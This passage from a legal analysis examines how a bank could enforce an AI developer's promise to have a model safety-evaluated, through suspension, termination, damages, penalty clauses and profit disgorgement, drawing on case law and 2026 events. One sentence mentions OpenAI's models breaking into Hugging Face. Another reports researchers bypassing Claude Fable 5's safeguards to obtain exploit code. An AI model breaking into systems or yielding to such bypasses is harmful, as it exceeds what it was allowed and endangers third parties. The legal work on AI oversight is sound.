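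An investor that has already paid in full has almost nothing left to withhold. It may have votes or a board seat, but it can't get its money back unless it negotiated that right at the start. A lender is better placed, because loan agreements commonly let it demand early repayment after a serious breach. If repaying early would bankrupt the developer, however, the lender could lose much of its money, so it may prefer to overlook the breach in exchange for a fee.

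None of these three can switch off a hosted model that other people are using. A supplier of computing power sometimes can.

### Parler v. Amazon Web Services

Parler, a social network popular with American conservatives, ran on servers rented from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. On January 9, 2021, three days after the attack on the US Capitol, AWS told Parler that it would suspend the account at 11:59 p.m. the next day because Parler had no effective way to deal with posts encouraging violence. Parler went offline that night and sued AWS the following morning.

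Judge Barbara Rothstein held a hearing on January 14 and refused on January 21 to make AWS restore the service. Her reasons are in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2021). Parler relied on a clause that gave a party in material breach 30 days to cure, but the next clause allowed AWS to end the contract "immediately upon notice" whenever it had the right to suspend. AWS could suspend if it determined that Parler was "in breach." Parler did not deny that it was in breach, and it acknowledged a backlog of some 26,000 posts that potentially encouraged violence.

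Parler also argued that the shutdown could put it out of business, which can count as irreparable harm. But it had conceded that money could compensate for much of the harm, and Rothstein thought this greatly weakened its case. She also rejected the idea that the public interest favored forcing AWS to host violent content.

A supplier that suspends a developer would have the same advantage, because the developer would have to meet the test for a preliminary injunction while its model stayed offline. When AWS suspended Parler, it gave less than two days' warning, and Parler was offline for ten days before the court ruled.

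However, AWS could read Parler's posts, and Parler did not dispute what they were. A company that rents out servers normally can't tell whether a customer has had a model evaluated, so it would need a right to see the evaluator's report. AWS's terms seem to have become slightly stricter for AWS. ConductAtlas, a website that compares companies' terms of service, quotes a newer version under which AWS must "reasonably determine" that the customer is in "material breach."

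AWS can also suspend a customer whose use of its services poses a security risk to "any third party," according to ConductAtlas, and this ground may suit AI better. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, a supplier with that clause in its contract would have had a good argument for suspending the servers the models ran on.

A large AI developer is also harder to take offline than Parler, which returned with a new host after about a month. Anthropic spreads its computing across Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and others, as an analyst pointed out in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*. If one of them suspended service, Anthropic might have to ration access, but it could probably keep its most important model running. Suspension would take the model offline only if the suppliers acted together or the developer depended on one of them.

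Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX, signed in May 2026, cover about 325,000 AI chips for $1.25bn a month. Elon Musk wrote on X that SpaceX could "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity." *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the companies' press release did not mention such a right and that it is unclear whether the contract includes one. If it does, a judge would struggle to decide what counts as harming humanity.

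SpaceX's filing does disclose that, after the first three months, either side can end the agreements on 90 days' notice. SpaceX would not have to prove a breach, but Anthropic would have three months to find other servers. SpaceX would also give up $15bn a year, although it could use the chips for its own models. Since those models compete with Anthropic's, a judge might reasonably wonder whether safety was the real reason for a suspension. Gene Munster, an investor whom Roytburg interviewed, worried less about the provision than about "who's running the provision," because Musk often changes his mind.

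### The risk of wrongful termination

A promisee that wrongly treats a breach as material can owe damages itself. In Walker v. Harrison (1957), the Michigan Supreme Court called the decision to treat a breach as material "fraught with peril." A dry cleaner had rented a neon sign under a three-year contract that included maintenance. Somebody threw a tomato at the sign, and it also had rust and cobwebs. The dry cleaner called the sign company repeatedly, got no help, and stopped paying. The court held that the neglect was not material, so the dry cleaner had broken the contract and owed about $5,200.

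The developer would compare the skipped evaluation to the cleaning of the sign, a minor extra in a contract for something else. The comparison is weak if the contract makes the evaluation central, but the bank can't be sure a judge would agree.

Suspending performance instead of terminating is still risky, because a party that suspends when the other side has committed no material breach is itself in breach, according to LAGBD's *Suspend performance or terminate a contract for material breach under US law*. If both sides stop performing and blame each other, a court may hold liable whichever side committed the first material breach, according to a construction law text published by the law firm Faegre Drinker. The developer might therefore search the bank's record for late payments or misuse of the model.

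The possible cost of terminating is large compared with what the bank has at stake. Suppose it terminates with a year and $100m of fees left, half of which would have been profit for the developer. If the termination was wrongful, the bank could owe $50m. Even a 1-in-100 chance of owing that much is an expected cost of $500,000, ten times the bank's expected loss from an accident. The bank would also have to move its systems to another company's model. A bank that thinks only of its own interests will probably complain and keep paying.

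The contract can be drafted to reduce this risk. It can state that any release without the evaluator's report is a material breach, or it can allow suspension for any breach of the safety clause. AWS's contract with Parler allowed suspension for a breach of any term. The contract can also limit what the bank owes if the bank suspends in good faith but turns out to be wrong. The developer will resist this limit, because a customer that regretted the deal could use a safety complaint as an excuse to stop paying.

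### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, the US government used its regulatory powers, not a contract, to force Anthropic to take Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 offline. Anthropic had released both on June 9. They shared one underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

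Amazon researchers found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. According to the administration, Anthropic did not take Amazon's concerns seriously. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that the government asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted.

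On Friday, June 12, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic received a Commerce Department directive to stop all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and on its own staff, from using either model. The department used its power under the Export Control Reform Act to tell a company that a particular export needs a license, and it gave Anthropic about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Violating such an order can lead to criminal penalties.

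Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Kahn (2026) had reported the shutdown in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* by 12:25 a.m. on Saturday.

Anthropic objected the same day but complied. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company wrote that the letter gave no details of the security concern, and that the demonstration it had reviewed found only minor, previously known flaws that other public models could also find. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

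It then trained an additional classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reported that the classifier blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocked harmless coding requests more often. On June 26 the government allowed Mythos to return to more than 100 American companies and agencies. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable came back the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

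*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) summarizes three commitments by Anthropic that Lutnick listed in his letter. Anthropic would look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments." He set no criteria for doing so and promised no hearing. His June 26 letter had contained a similar reservation, and he had kept the power to change the list of approved organizations "at any time," according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*.

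A lender follows much the same steps when it stops paying out a loan, waits for the borrower to fix the problem and then resumes on new terms. But the government did not have to show that Anthropic had broken a promise, and it could stop everyone's access, not just its own. A private promisee can't acquire that power by contract with one developer. The government also acted quickly, but on evidence that Anthropic disputed and that nobody independent had reviewed. The order worked only because Anthropic hosted the models.

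Anthropic's customers lost access for almost three weeks and had no say. Spencer Fane advises such customers to negotiate fee reductions, help moving to another model, and eventually a right to terminate if a government order takes a model offline. The bank might want those terms too, but it should be careful about applying them when the developer voluntarily withdraws a model. If the developer would lose fees and customers by withdrawing a risky model, it has another reason to leave the model running.

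## Putting a money value on the breach

If the developer has already released the model without the evaluation, the bank can sue for damages. Unlike an injunction, damages don't depend on the judge's discretion. If the bank proves a breach, it is entitled to at least a token sum, though it will be hard to recover more than that.

### The formula

Section 347 of the Restatement, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Remedies*, gives the formula for expectation damages:

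> damages = loss in value + other loss − costs and losses avoided

Loss in value is the difference between what the promised performance would have been worth to the promisee and what the promisee received. Other loss is any further expense or harm resulting from the breach. The promisee then subtracts from the total of the two whatever it saved by not having to perform its own side.

The formula handles ordinary commercial losses well. Suppose the bank justifiably ends the contract with a year left and $100m in fees still to pay, pays a rival developer $108m for equivalent access, and spends $3m moving its systems. It has lost access worth $108m, spent another $3m and saved $100m in fees, so its damages are $11m.

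If the bank keeps using the model, it has the access it paid for and lacks only the evaluation. A judge might then consider four amounts.

| Possible award | What it represents | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| $100m | Everyone's expected loss: a 1-in-1,000 chance of $100bn | Nearly all of it belongs to outsiders |
| $5m | The cost of the missing evaluation | It may far exceed what the evaluation was worth to the bank |
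| $50,000 | The bank's own expected loss: a 1-in-1,000 chance of $50m | No accident has happened, and the odds are hard to prove |
| Nominal damages, often $1 | Recognition that the developer broke its promise | None, once the bank proves a breach |

### Losses to people outside the contract

A judge would not award the bank $100m, because expectation damages compensate the promisee for its own loss, and $99.95m of that expected loss falls on people who are not parties to the contract. The bank would also have no duty to pass the money on to them.

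English law has a few exceptions to the rule that a party can recover only for its own loss. In Linden Gardens v Lenesta Sludge (1993), the House of Lords let a company that had hired builders recover damages for a loss that fell on the property's later owner. The builders could foresee that someone else would own the building, and the new owner had no claim against them. That reasoning would be hard to extend from one identifiable buyer to the public at large.

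Twitter's contract with Elon Musk led to a clear American ruling on this point. When a takeover fails, the target company's shareholders lose the most because they miss the premium the buyer had agreed to pay above the market price. But the company signs the merger agreement, not its shareholders, so Twitter's agreement provided that the company's damages would include the premium its shareholders had lost.

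Luigi Crispo, a Twitter shareholder, sued Musk to make him complete the purchase. After the sale closed, Crispo asked for legal fees, arguing that his lawsuit had helped bring it about. In Crispo v. Musk (October 2023), Chancellor McCormick refused. She reasoned that Twitter itself had no right to the premium shareholders would have received in the sale, so a term letting it collect that premium as damages would be an unenforceable penalty. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Delaware Chancery Court Addresses Benefit-of-the-Bargain Damages in Busted Deals*, her decision indicates that only shareholders could sue for the premium, and only if the agreement made them third-party beneficiaries. She thought that even if Twitter's agreement did that, Crispo could not use the right while Twitter was still trying to force the sale.

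A clause stating that the bank's damages include harm to the public would probably fail for the same reason, since the bank cannot make someone else's loss its own by saying so in the contract.

Delaware's legislature changed the rule for mergers within a year. Since August 2024, section 261(a)(1) of the state's General Corporation Law has allowed a merger agreement to require a defaulting buyer to pay the lost premium, and has let the target company keep the money. Shareholders benefit indirectly because they own the company. A similar statute for safety clauses would have to send the money somewhere other than the bank, perhaps to a compensation fund, because the public does not own the bank.

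California's Attorney General would have a similar problem with OpenAI's memorandum. The state buys nothing from OpenAI under that agreement, so a breach would cost it little or no money of its own.

Even an award of $100m would not have deterred the developer, which earned $300m by skipping the evaluation. On these figures, the developer could compensate everyone for the added risk and keep $200m. An economist might take that as a reason to allow the breach, but the conclusion depends heavily on the size of the added risk. If it were 1 in 100, the expected loss to everyone would be $1bn, more than three times the developer's gain, while the bank's own expected loss would be only $500,000. Some of the $300m might also be sales taken from slower rivals, which would not make society any richer.

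### Foreseeable losses

A promisee can recover only for losses that the promisor had reason to foresee when it made the contract. The rule comes from Hadley v Baxendale (1854). A flour mill's crankshaft had broken, and the millers hired a carrier to deliver it as a pattern for a new one. The carrier delivered it several days late, which kept the mill idle longer. The court held that the jury should not have considered the lost profits. As the judges saw the facts, the carrier knew only that it was carrying a mill's broken shaft, and for all it knew the millers had a spare.

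Under Hadley, the promisor is liable for losses that arise naturally from the breach, and for unusual losses if it knew of the special circumstances that made them likely. Section 351 of the Restatement similarly requires the loss to be foreseeable as a "probable result" of the breach.

The developer will argue that an accident with odds of 1 in 1,000 is not a probable result of the breach. English judges have asked whether a loss was "not unlikely". In The Heron II (1967), Lord Reid said it was not unlikely that the top card of a shuffled pack would be a diamond, but that most people would not say the same of the nine of diamonds, where the odds are 51 to 1 against. The bank's accident is about 20 times less likely than drawing the nine of diamonds.

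The bank has a good argument that the accident was foreseeable, because the parties wrote the testing clause with an unlikely accident in mind. Lawyers can strengthen this argument by describing the danger in the contract's opening recitals, which the Restatement's commentary accepts as evidence of what the parties could foresee. A sentence there could also name the losses the bank fears, such as fraud committed with the model's help, without any disadvantage to the bank.

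A judge could still reduce the award, because section 351(3) allows a court to limit damages for foreseeable losses to avoid "disproportionate compensation". This is a bigger risk for a small customer than for the bank, which is paying $200m. A startup that pays $10,000 for access and then claims $50m would seem to be asking the developer to act as its insurer.

### Proving the amount

Section 352 of the Restatement limits damages to the amount that the evidence establishes with reasonable certainty. In one of its examples, a publisher breaks a contract to publish a novel, and the novelist can't find another publisher. If nobody can reasonably estimate the lost royalties, the novelist gets only nominal damages. Under Massachusetts' model jury instruction, *Contracts* (2024), the plaintiff does not need to prove damages with mathematical certainty but must give jurors enough evidence that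 they do not have to speculate.

The bank example assumes an added risk of 1 in 1,000 for simplicity. In a real case, one expert might put the added risk at 1 in 100 and another at 1 in 100,000, which would make the bank's expected loss $500,000 or $500. A judge who saw no way to choose between them could award nominal damages of $1.

The evaluation would have been the best evidence of the risk. The Restatement's commentary gives the bank some help, since it says that courts generally resolve doubts against the party in breach and may accept less certainty if the breach was willful. But the commentary addresses cases where the promisee has clearly suffered a significant loss and only the amount is in doubt, whereas before an accident the developer will deny that there was any loss.

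Under this rule, a developer also gains by knowing less about its own model. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) similarly argues that the threat of accident claims discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, so liability after the event is an inadequate way to govern advanced AI. A testing clause is meant to correct this by making investigation a duty, but it gives the developer little reason to investigate if breaking it costs $1.

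If the bank can't prove its expected loss, it can claim what it spent in reliance on the contract. It might have paid consultants $400,000 to set up a system for reviewing the evaluator's report, and it will have invoices to prove that. The developer could still object that the bank will use the same system for reports on later models.

### Whether added risk is a loss

*McGregor on Damages* (McGregor, 2009), a leading English textbook, distinguishes past from future events. A court decides on the balance of probabilities what caused a past loss, so it treats a cause that is 51% likely as certain and disregards one that is 49% likely. When it estimates future loss, it takes account of chances.

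Suppose the accident happens and the bank loses $50m. The bank must show that the breach probably caused the loss. If the risk of such an accident was 3 in 1,000 without the evaluation and would have been 2 in 1,000 with it, the breach accounts for only one in three such accidents. The bank's claim would fail unless it could trace the accident to a flaw the evaluator would have found. The developer would also argue that even a damning report would not have barred the release, but that argument is much weaker if the contract has an approval clause.

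The bank also has to take reasonable steps to limit its losses. In 1924, Rockingham County, North Carolina, canceled a bridge contract after the builder had spent about $1,900. The builder kept working and claimed more than $18,000, but a federal appeals court held in 1929 that it could not recover for work done after the cancellation. If a bank learned of the missing evaluation, kept running its payments through the model, and then had a payments failure, it would face a similar objection.

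Until an accident happened, the bank would have to claim damages for a lost chance. The classic case is an English dispute over a beauty contest. According to E-Law Resources' *Chaplin v Hicks*, the theater manager Seymour Hicks had promised to interview 50 finalists and give 12 of them jobs. One finalist, an actress, got her invitation too late to attend. Hicks argued that nobody could value her chance, but she kept the £100 that the jury had awarded. In *Chaplin v. Hicks* (1911), the Court of Appeal held that a lost chance can justify substantial damages, even when the outcome depended on someone else's choice.

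American courts have recently awarded much larger sums for lost chances. The drug company Alexion bought a smaller company, Syntimmune, for $400m plus further payments if Syntimmune's main drug reached certain milestones. Alexion promised to make commercially reasonable efforts to develop the drug, but dropped it in December 2021. The Delaware Court of Chancery found a breach in 2024, and in June 2025 it weighted the missed payments by their probability and discounted them for time, according to *Calculating Earnout Damages* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025). The award came to more than $180m, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025).

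Goodwin reports that Alexion, in its internal modeling, lowered its estimate of the drug's chance of success against one disease from 30% to 10%. An AI developer may have similar estimates of the risk from its models, and the bank should ask for them once the lawsuit begins.

In a case about Johnson & Johnson's purchase of Auris, a maker of surgical robots, the same court used odds the parties had estimated at the time of the merger. It awarded $900m for missed milestones, according to Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that represented the sellers in the Alexion case. Johnson & Johnson appealed. The parties to a safety clause could also write down their estimate of the risk when they sign, though a developer's lawyers would almost certainly advise against it.

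The bank's claim differs from those of the actress and the drug company's former owners, who had already lost a chance of gaining something because of the breach. The bank still has its money but now faces a slightly higher chance of losing some of it. Over time, it will become clear whether the accident happens.

Courts tend to use that later knowledge. In Golden Strait v Nippon Yusen (2007), a shipping company had abandoned a charter four years early. War then broke out in the Persian Gulf, which would have allowed the company to cancel anyway. The House of Lords awarded no damages for the period after it could have cancelled. If the bank's case came to trial after the model had run safely for two years and been retired, a judge would probably value the bank's loss from the added risk at zero.

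Many cases would take that long. The claim in *Shareholder Representative Services, LLC v. Alexion Pharmaceuticals, Inc* dates from 2020, and on August 3, 2026, the Delaware Court of Chancery was still deciding, in a letter to the lawyers, how to calculate interest.

A federal court might refuse to hear a claim based on risk alone. In TransUnion v. Ramirez (2021), a case about inaccurate credit files, the Supreme Court held that a risk of future harm that never materializes does not by itself let someone sue for damages. The federal appeals court in Chicago held in Dinerstein v. Google (2023) that a breach of contract that causes no actual harm is not enough to sue on either. State courts do not have to follow this rule, which gives the bank another reason to want its disputes heard in Delaware's courts.

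The bank could avoid much of this argument by buying insurance. If it reasonably paid an extra $150,000 in premiums because of the missing evaluation, it could show the judge a bill instead of a probability. Otherwise, its best response is that it paid for an evaluation it didn't get.

### The cost of the missing evaluation

Under section 348 of the Restatement, a promisee can sometimes claim the reasonable cost of having the promised work done, unless that cost is clearly disproportionate to the loss in value. Open Casebook's *Remedies* reprints two American cases about damaged land in which the courts approached this differently.

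In Groves v. John Wunder (1939), a company leased 24 acres near Minneapolis to dig gravel and promised to leave the ground level. It took the best gravel and deliberately left the ground uneven. Leveling the land would have cost more than $60,000, but the land would then have been worth only $12,160. The Minnesota Supreme Court held that the owner could claim the cost of leveling the land, because otherwise the company would profit from its bad faith.

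Willie and Lucille Peevyhouse leased their Oklahoma farm to a coal company, which promised to restore the land after strip mining. They had refused to sign without that promise. The company did not do the work, which would have cost about $29,000 and added $300 to the farm's value. A jury awarded $5,000. In Peevyhouse v. Garland Coal (1962), the Oklahoma Supreme Court cut this to $300 by five votes to four. The majority thought restoration was "merely incidental" to the purpose of mining coal and that its cost was grossly out of proportion to its benefit.

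The bank's numbers are worryingly close to the Peevyhouses'. The evaluation costs 100 times the bank's expected loss, and restoring the farm would have cost 97 times the value it added. In the Minnesota case, the cost was only about five times the land's value. The evaluation also accounts for just 2.5% of the contract price, so the developer would argue that it was incidental. The developer skipped the evaluation deliberately, which helps the bank because the Minnesota judges gave weight to deliberate breach. But only three of the court's seven justices supported that decision, which weakens it as precedent.

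The bank's strongest argument draws on an earlier Oklahoma case, in which the court awarded a landowner the full cost of a well that a company had promised to drill and hadn't. When the court ruled against the Peevyhouses, it distinguished that case because drilling yields valuable geological information even if there is no oil. An evaluation is also mainly a source of information, so the bank could argue for the full $5m even under the Peevyhouse rule.

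The Restatement also has an example that weakens the bank's case. One landowner promises a neighbor to drill an exploratory well and then refuses, but other exploration shows that the region has no oil, so the neighbor's expectation interest is zero. If other people later tested the AI model thoroughly and found nothing wrong, the developer would say that the bank had lost nothing either. The bank could reply that it wanted the test results before the release, when it could still have decided not to use the model.

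English law allows an award between the two extremes. Stephen Forsyth ordered a swimming pool with a maximum depth of 7 feet 6 inches, but the builders made it 6 feet 9 inches, with only 6 feet where people would dive. The pool was safe and worth as much as the one he had ordered. Rebuilding it to the agreed depth would have cost £21,560. In *Ruxley Electronics and Construction Ltd v Forsyth* (1995), the House of Lords refused him that sum because the expense was out of all proportion to the benefit, but restored the trial judge's award of £2,500 for his lost enjoyment.

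Lord Mustill said that a promise can be worth more to the promisee than the financial gain it brings, and that the law should compensate for the loss of that extra value. He added that where a contract is purely commercial, the loss will often be only financial. A charity that bargained for an evaluation to protect the public would therefore have a better claim than a bank. But the £2,500 awarded in the swimming pool case was modest, and a judge would have little basis for valuing a charity's peace of mind.

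Another judge, Lord Jauncey, wrote that when a builder entirely fails to achieve the contract's objective, the cost of achieving it may well be the right measure of damages. If the objective was the evaluation, a developer that never hired the evaluator has failed entirely, but if the objective was access to AI models, its failure looks more like that of the builder who made the pool too shallow.

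Economists have not settled which measure is better. Wickelgren, in *Cost of completion versus diminution of value damages for deliberate breach*, models a court that can't observe how much the buyer personally values the work. He finds that awarding the full cost of completion can deter breaches that would make the parties better off overall, while awarding only the lost market value can encourage breaches that make them worse off. Neither measure would deter the developer in the bank's case, because it could pay the $5m and still be $295m ahead.

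The bank can improve its chances of getting the $5m by buying an evaluation of the released model. The trial judge in the swimming pool case doubted that Forsyth would ever build a new pool, which counted against his claim. The bank could also state in the contract that the evaluation is one of the main purposes of the deal and that the bank would not have signed without it. The Peevyhouses had also insisted on their clause, but they proved this with testimony about the negotiations, which the majority gave little weight.

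A government promisee may find it easier to claim the cost of finishing the work. The dissenting judge in the Minnesota case wanted to limit the owner to the change in market value, but he made an exception for public works such as sewers and highways. They have no market value, so he thought the cost of finishing them was the only possible measure of damages. An evaluation ordered to protect the public has no market value either.

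### Caps and excluded losses

AI suppliers' standard terms usually reduce these sums further. In the versions published in 2025, Anthropic's commercial terms excluded consequential, incidental and indirect damages, including lost profits, lost data and the cost of buying substitute services. The terms limited liability for any other loss to the fees the customer had paid in the previous 12 months. OpenAI's business terms also excluded consequential loss and had a similar 12-month limit. A bank spending $200m would negotiate its own contract, but the developer's lawyers would probably start from terms like these.

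The exclusion of consequential loss could do the bank more harm than the cap. After an accident, much of its $50m loss would probably be lost business and the cost of compensating its own customers, and the developer would argue that all of this is consequential loss. The exclusion for substitute services might even bar recovery of the $5m, if a judge regarded the bank's own evaluation as a substitute for the promised one.

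A cap based on past fees is also lowest at the start of the contract. If the bank pays in equal monthly installments, it will have paid $25m after three months. If an accident happened at that point, half of the bank's $50m loss would be above the cap, even if no exclusion applied. The cap would reach $50m only after six months of payments.

A deliberate breach does not necessarily remove the cap. In Metropolitan Life v. Noble Lowndes (1994), a software company abandoned an insurer's project because it wanted more money. The contract excluded consequential loss except where it arose from "willful acts" or gross negligence. New York's highest court held that "willful acts" meant genuinely harmful conduct, which did not include choosing not to perform for financial reasons. A developer that skipped an evaluation to earn $300m would rely on that decision. The bank would argue that exposing the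 public to danger is much worse than abandoning an unprofitable software project, and might succeed in showing gross negligence.

California law forbids a company to contract out of liability for willful injury. The state's supreme court confirmed in New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products (2025) that this rule also covers caps on damages. But the rule does not apply to a pure breach of contract, so the bank would need to show that the developer had also broken a duty that the law imposes regardless of the contract.

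The bank's lawyers should therefore ask for the safety clause to be exempt from the exclusion and the cap, or at least for a much higher cap of its own. They should also define the cost of a replacement evaluation as a recoverable direct loss. These changes would make the $5m fairly secure, and would protect the $50m claim if an accident happened and the bank could prove the cause. The bank would still need disgorgement, or a sum agreed in advance, to reach the developer's $300m profit.

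## Money awards that do not require proof of loss

A promisee that cannot prove its loss may still claim a substantial sum. It can agree with the developer, when they sign the contract, on the sum due for a breach, ask a court to take away the developer's profit from the breach, or claim the fee it could have charged for waiving the promise. Judges limit all three because contract damages are supposed to compensate the promisee, not punish the developer.

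### Sums fixed in the contract

With a liquidated damages clause, the bank would only have to prove that the developer released the model without the evaluator's report. It could then claim the agreed sum, unless the sum is a penalty. Section 356 of the Restatement requires the amount to be reasonable given the anticipated or actual loss and the difficulty of proving it. The commentary allows more leeway when proof is difficult, which should help the bank because the loss from a missing evaluation is very hard to prove.

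The reference to actual loss could hurt the bank later. In one of the Restatement's examples, a builder agrees to pay a racetrack owner $1,000 for each day's delay in finishing a grandstand. The builder finishes ten days late, but the owner has to wait a month for permission to open the track, so the delay certainly cost the owner nothing. The agreed sum is therefore an unenforceable penalty. A developer whose untested model had run for two years without an accident would argue that the bank had likewise lost nothing. California law is better for the bank because, under section 1671 of the state's Civil Code, such a clause in a commercial contract is valid unless the developer shows that it was unreasonable when the parties signed.

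English judges also assess the clause as of the date of signing. The leading case is the UK Supreme Court's *Cavendish Square Holding BV v Talal El Makdessi* (2015). Makdessi and a partner sold a controlling stake in the Middle Eastern advertising group he had founded for up to $147.5m, and promised not to compete with it. A seller who broke that promise would lose the later installments of the price and might have to sell his remaining shares cheaply. The court upheld these terms, holding that a clause is a penalty only if the burden on the party in breach is "out of all proportion to any legitimate interest" that the other party has in performance.

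That interest can go beyond compensation, and the court did not object to a clause meant to deter. In a companion case, it upheld an £85 charge against Barry Beavis, who had overstayed the free parking period in a retail park by almost an hour. The parking company had not lost any money, but the charge kept spaces free for the shops' customers and paid for running the scheme, according to Mondaq's *Cavendish Square Holding BV v Makdessi*.

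An older case is a closer parallel to a safety clause. Spain ordered warships from a Scottish shipbuilder, which agreed to pay £500 for each week of delay. When the ships came late, the builder argued that Spain had lost nothing, because ships delivered on time would probably have sunk with the rest of its fleet in the 1898 war against the United States. The House of Lords still enforced the clause in 1904. The protection a country lacks while it waits for a warship is hard to price, and so is the protection lost when a safety evaluation is missing.

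### A $20m clause and a $300m clause

Suppose the bank's contract requires the developer to pay $20m if it releases a model without the report. That is 400 times the bank's expected loss of $50,000, but less than half of what the bank would lose in an accident, and 10% of the contract price. An American judge could reasonably compare the $20m with any of these figures. The developer would cite a 2020 decision in which New York's highest court refused to let Columbia University collect a sum that was more than seven times what it would have received if its tenant, a supermarket, had performed.

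The bank would have a better answer if the contract explained where the $20m came from. The figure could include $5m for a replacement evaluation, with the rest covering extra insurance and the cost of running the bank's payments on another company's model for several weeks. An American judge might well enforce the clause then, and an English judge probably would, because the court in the Makdessi case strongly presumed that well-advised parties of similar bargaining power are the best judges of what is legitimate.

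A $300m clause would very likely fail in the United States. It is six times the bank's worst-case loss, and the only obvious basis for the figure is the developer's gain, which section 356 does not mention. In England, a judge would probably find $300m out of all proportion to a customer's interest. The bank could argue that a smaller sum would not have made the developer wait, but a promisee has no proper interest in simply punishing the other side. A government that bargained for the evaluation to protect the public would have a better chance, because it could point to the full $100bn cost of an accident.

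Asking for too much is risky because if an English or American judge finds that the sum is a penalty, the promisee usually loses the whole clause and has to prove its loss in the ordinary way. A French judge can instead reduce an excessive sum. The bank should also avoid setting the same $20m for every breach, because a single sum payable for both trivial and serious breaches looks like a penalty. Late notice should cost the developer much less than a missing evaluation.

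Careful drafting can sometimes avoid the penalty rule. In England the rule applies only to payments triggered by a breach, so the contract could allow the developer to release an untested model if it pays $300m. Judges look at the substance of such a term as well as its wording. Even if they upheld it, the bank would have given up the promise it needs to get an injunction, and the developer could put everyone else at risk by paying.

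### Snepp's profits

Frank Snepp joined the CIA in 1968 and agreed not to publish anything about the agency without its approval. He later wrote a book about its work in South Vietnam, misled officials into thinking he would submit the manuscript, and published it without doing so. He had received about $60,000 in advances by the time the government sued. For the purposes of the case, the government accepted that the book contained no classified information.

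The dispute was therefore much like one over a skipped evaluation. Snepp had avoided a review, and nobody had shown that the review would have found anything. The trial judge ordered him to surrender his profits, partly because the CIA's director had testified that books like Snepp's were scaring off foreign sources. An appeals court reversed that order. The government could then recover only nominal damages, plus punitive damages if it proved to a jury that Snepp had also committed a tort, such as deceit.

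In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), a majority of the US Supreme Court restored the trial judge's order. It thought the harm from such a book was generally "unquantifiable" and that nominal damages were "a hollow alternative, certain to deter no one." A trial over punitive damages might have forced the CIA to reveal the kind of secrets that Snepp had promised to protect. The majority also considered the order fair to authors, because they can publish without liability if they get clearance first and otherwise lose only what they gained from the breach.

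The bank would quote all of this, but it would have trouble relying on the decision's legal basis. Snepp's agreement began by stating that he was taking up a position of trust, and a person who abuses such a position normally has to give up the profits. A developer and a bank are two businesses, each looking after its own interests, and describing their relationship in the contract as one of trust would probably not change that. A government agency that shared classified information with a developer in return for a testing promise would have a stronger claim.

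Justice John Paul Stevens and two colleagues dissented. Stevens objected that neither of Snepp's agreements with the CIA mentioned this remedy. He also reasoned that the CIA would have had to clear the book unchanged, because it contained no classified information. Snepp would then have earned the same money, so in Stevens's view taking it would unjustly enrich the government. An AI developer would similarly argue that its model would have passed the evaluation.

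The government has since used the precedent. In 2020 a federal judge in Virginia ordered the former intelligence contractor Edward Snowden to give up more than $5m from his memoir and speeches. The government also pursued John Bolton's earnings after it failed to stop his book, but it dropped that case in June 2021.

### Blake's royalties

English courts reached a similar result without finding that the defendant held a position of trust. George Blake, a British intelligence officer, spied for the Soviet Union, received a 42-year prison sentence in 1961, and escaped to Moscow. In 1989 he agreed to publish his autobiography for £150,000, although he had promised on joining the service not to disclose official information. The publisher had already paid him about £60,000, which nobody could recover, so the government claimed the other £90,000. None of the information in the book was still confidential.

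In *Attorney General v. Blake and Another* (2000), the House of Lords awarded the government a sum equal to the unpaid royalties. Lord Nicholls wrote that a court could take the profits of a breach of contract in exceptional cases where other remedies were inadequate. As a guide, he asked whether the promisee had a legitimate interest in preventing the profitable activity. Neither a deliberate breach nor doing the very thing one had promised not to do was enough by itself. He thought Blake's promise was very close to a duty of trust, which makes the case harder for a commercial customer to use.

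One of his examples does fit a developer that publishes weights without notice. A party to a confidentiality agreement might publish the secret before the other side can get to court, making an injunction useless. He also discussed suppliers who skimp by providing a cheaper service than the customer paid for. They should refund the difference as ordinary damages, which might again give the bank about $5m, but not the $300m.

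English judges have rarely made ordinary businesses give up profits from a breach of contract. One exception is Esso v Niad (2001), in which a filling station took Esso's financial support for lower fuel prices but charged more than agreed. Esso could not show which sales it had lost, so the judge allowed it to claim the station's gain.

### Kansas v. Nebraska and deliberate breach

Kansas and Nebraska share the Republican River under an interstate agreement. According to Quimbee's *Kansas v. Nebraska*, Nebraska took about 17% more than its share, and the water was worth more on Nebraska's farms than on Kansas's. Nebraska could therefore pay for everything Kansas lost and still profit, as the AI developer could after paying the bank's damages.

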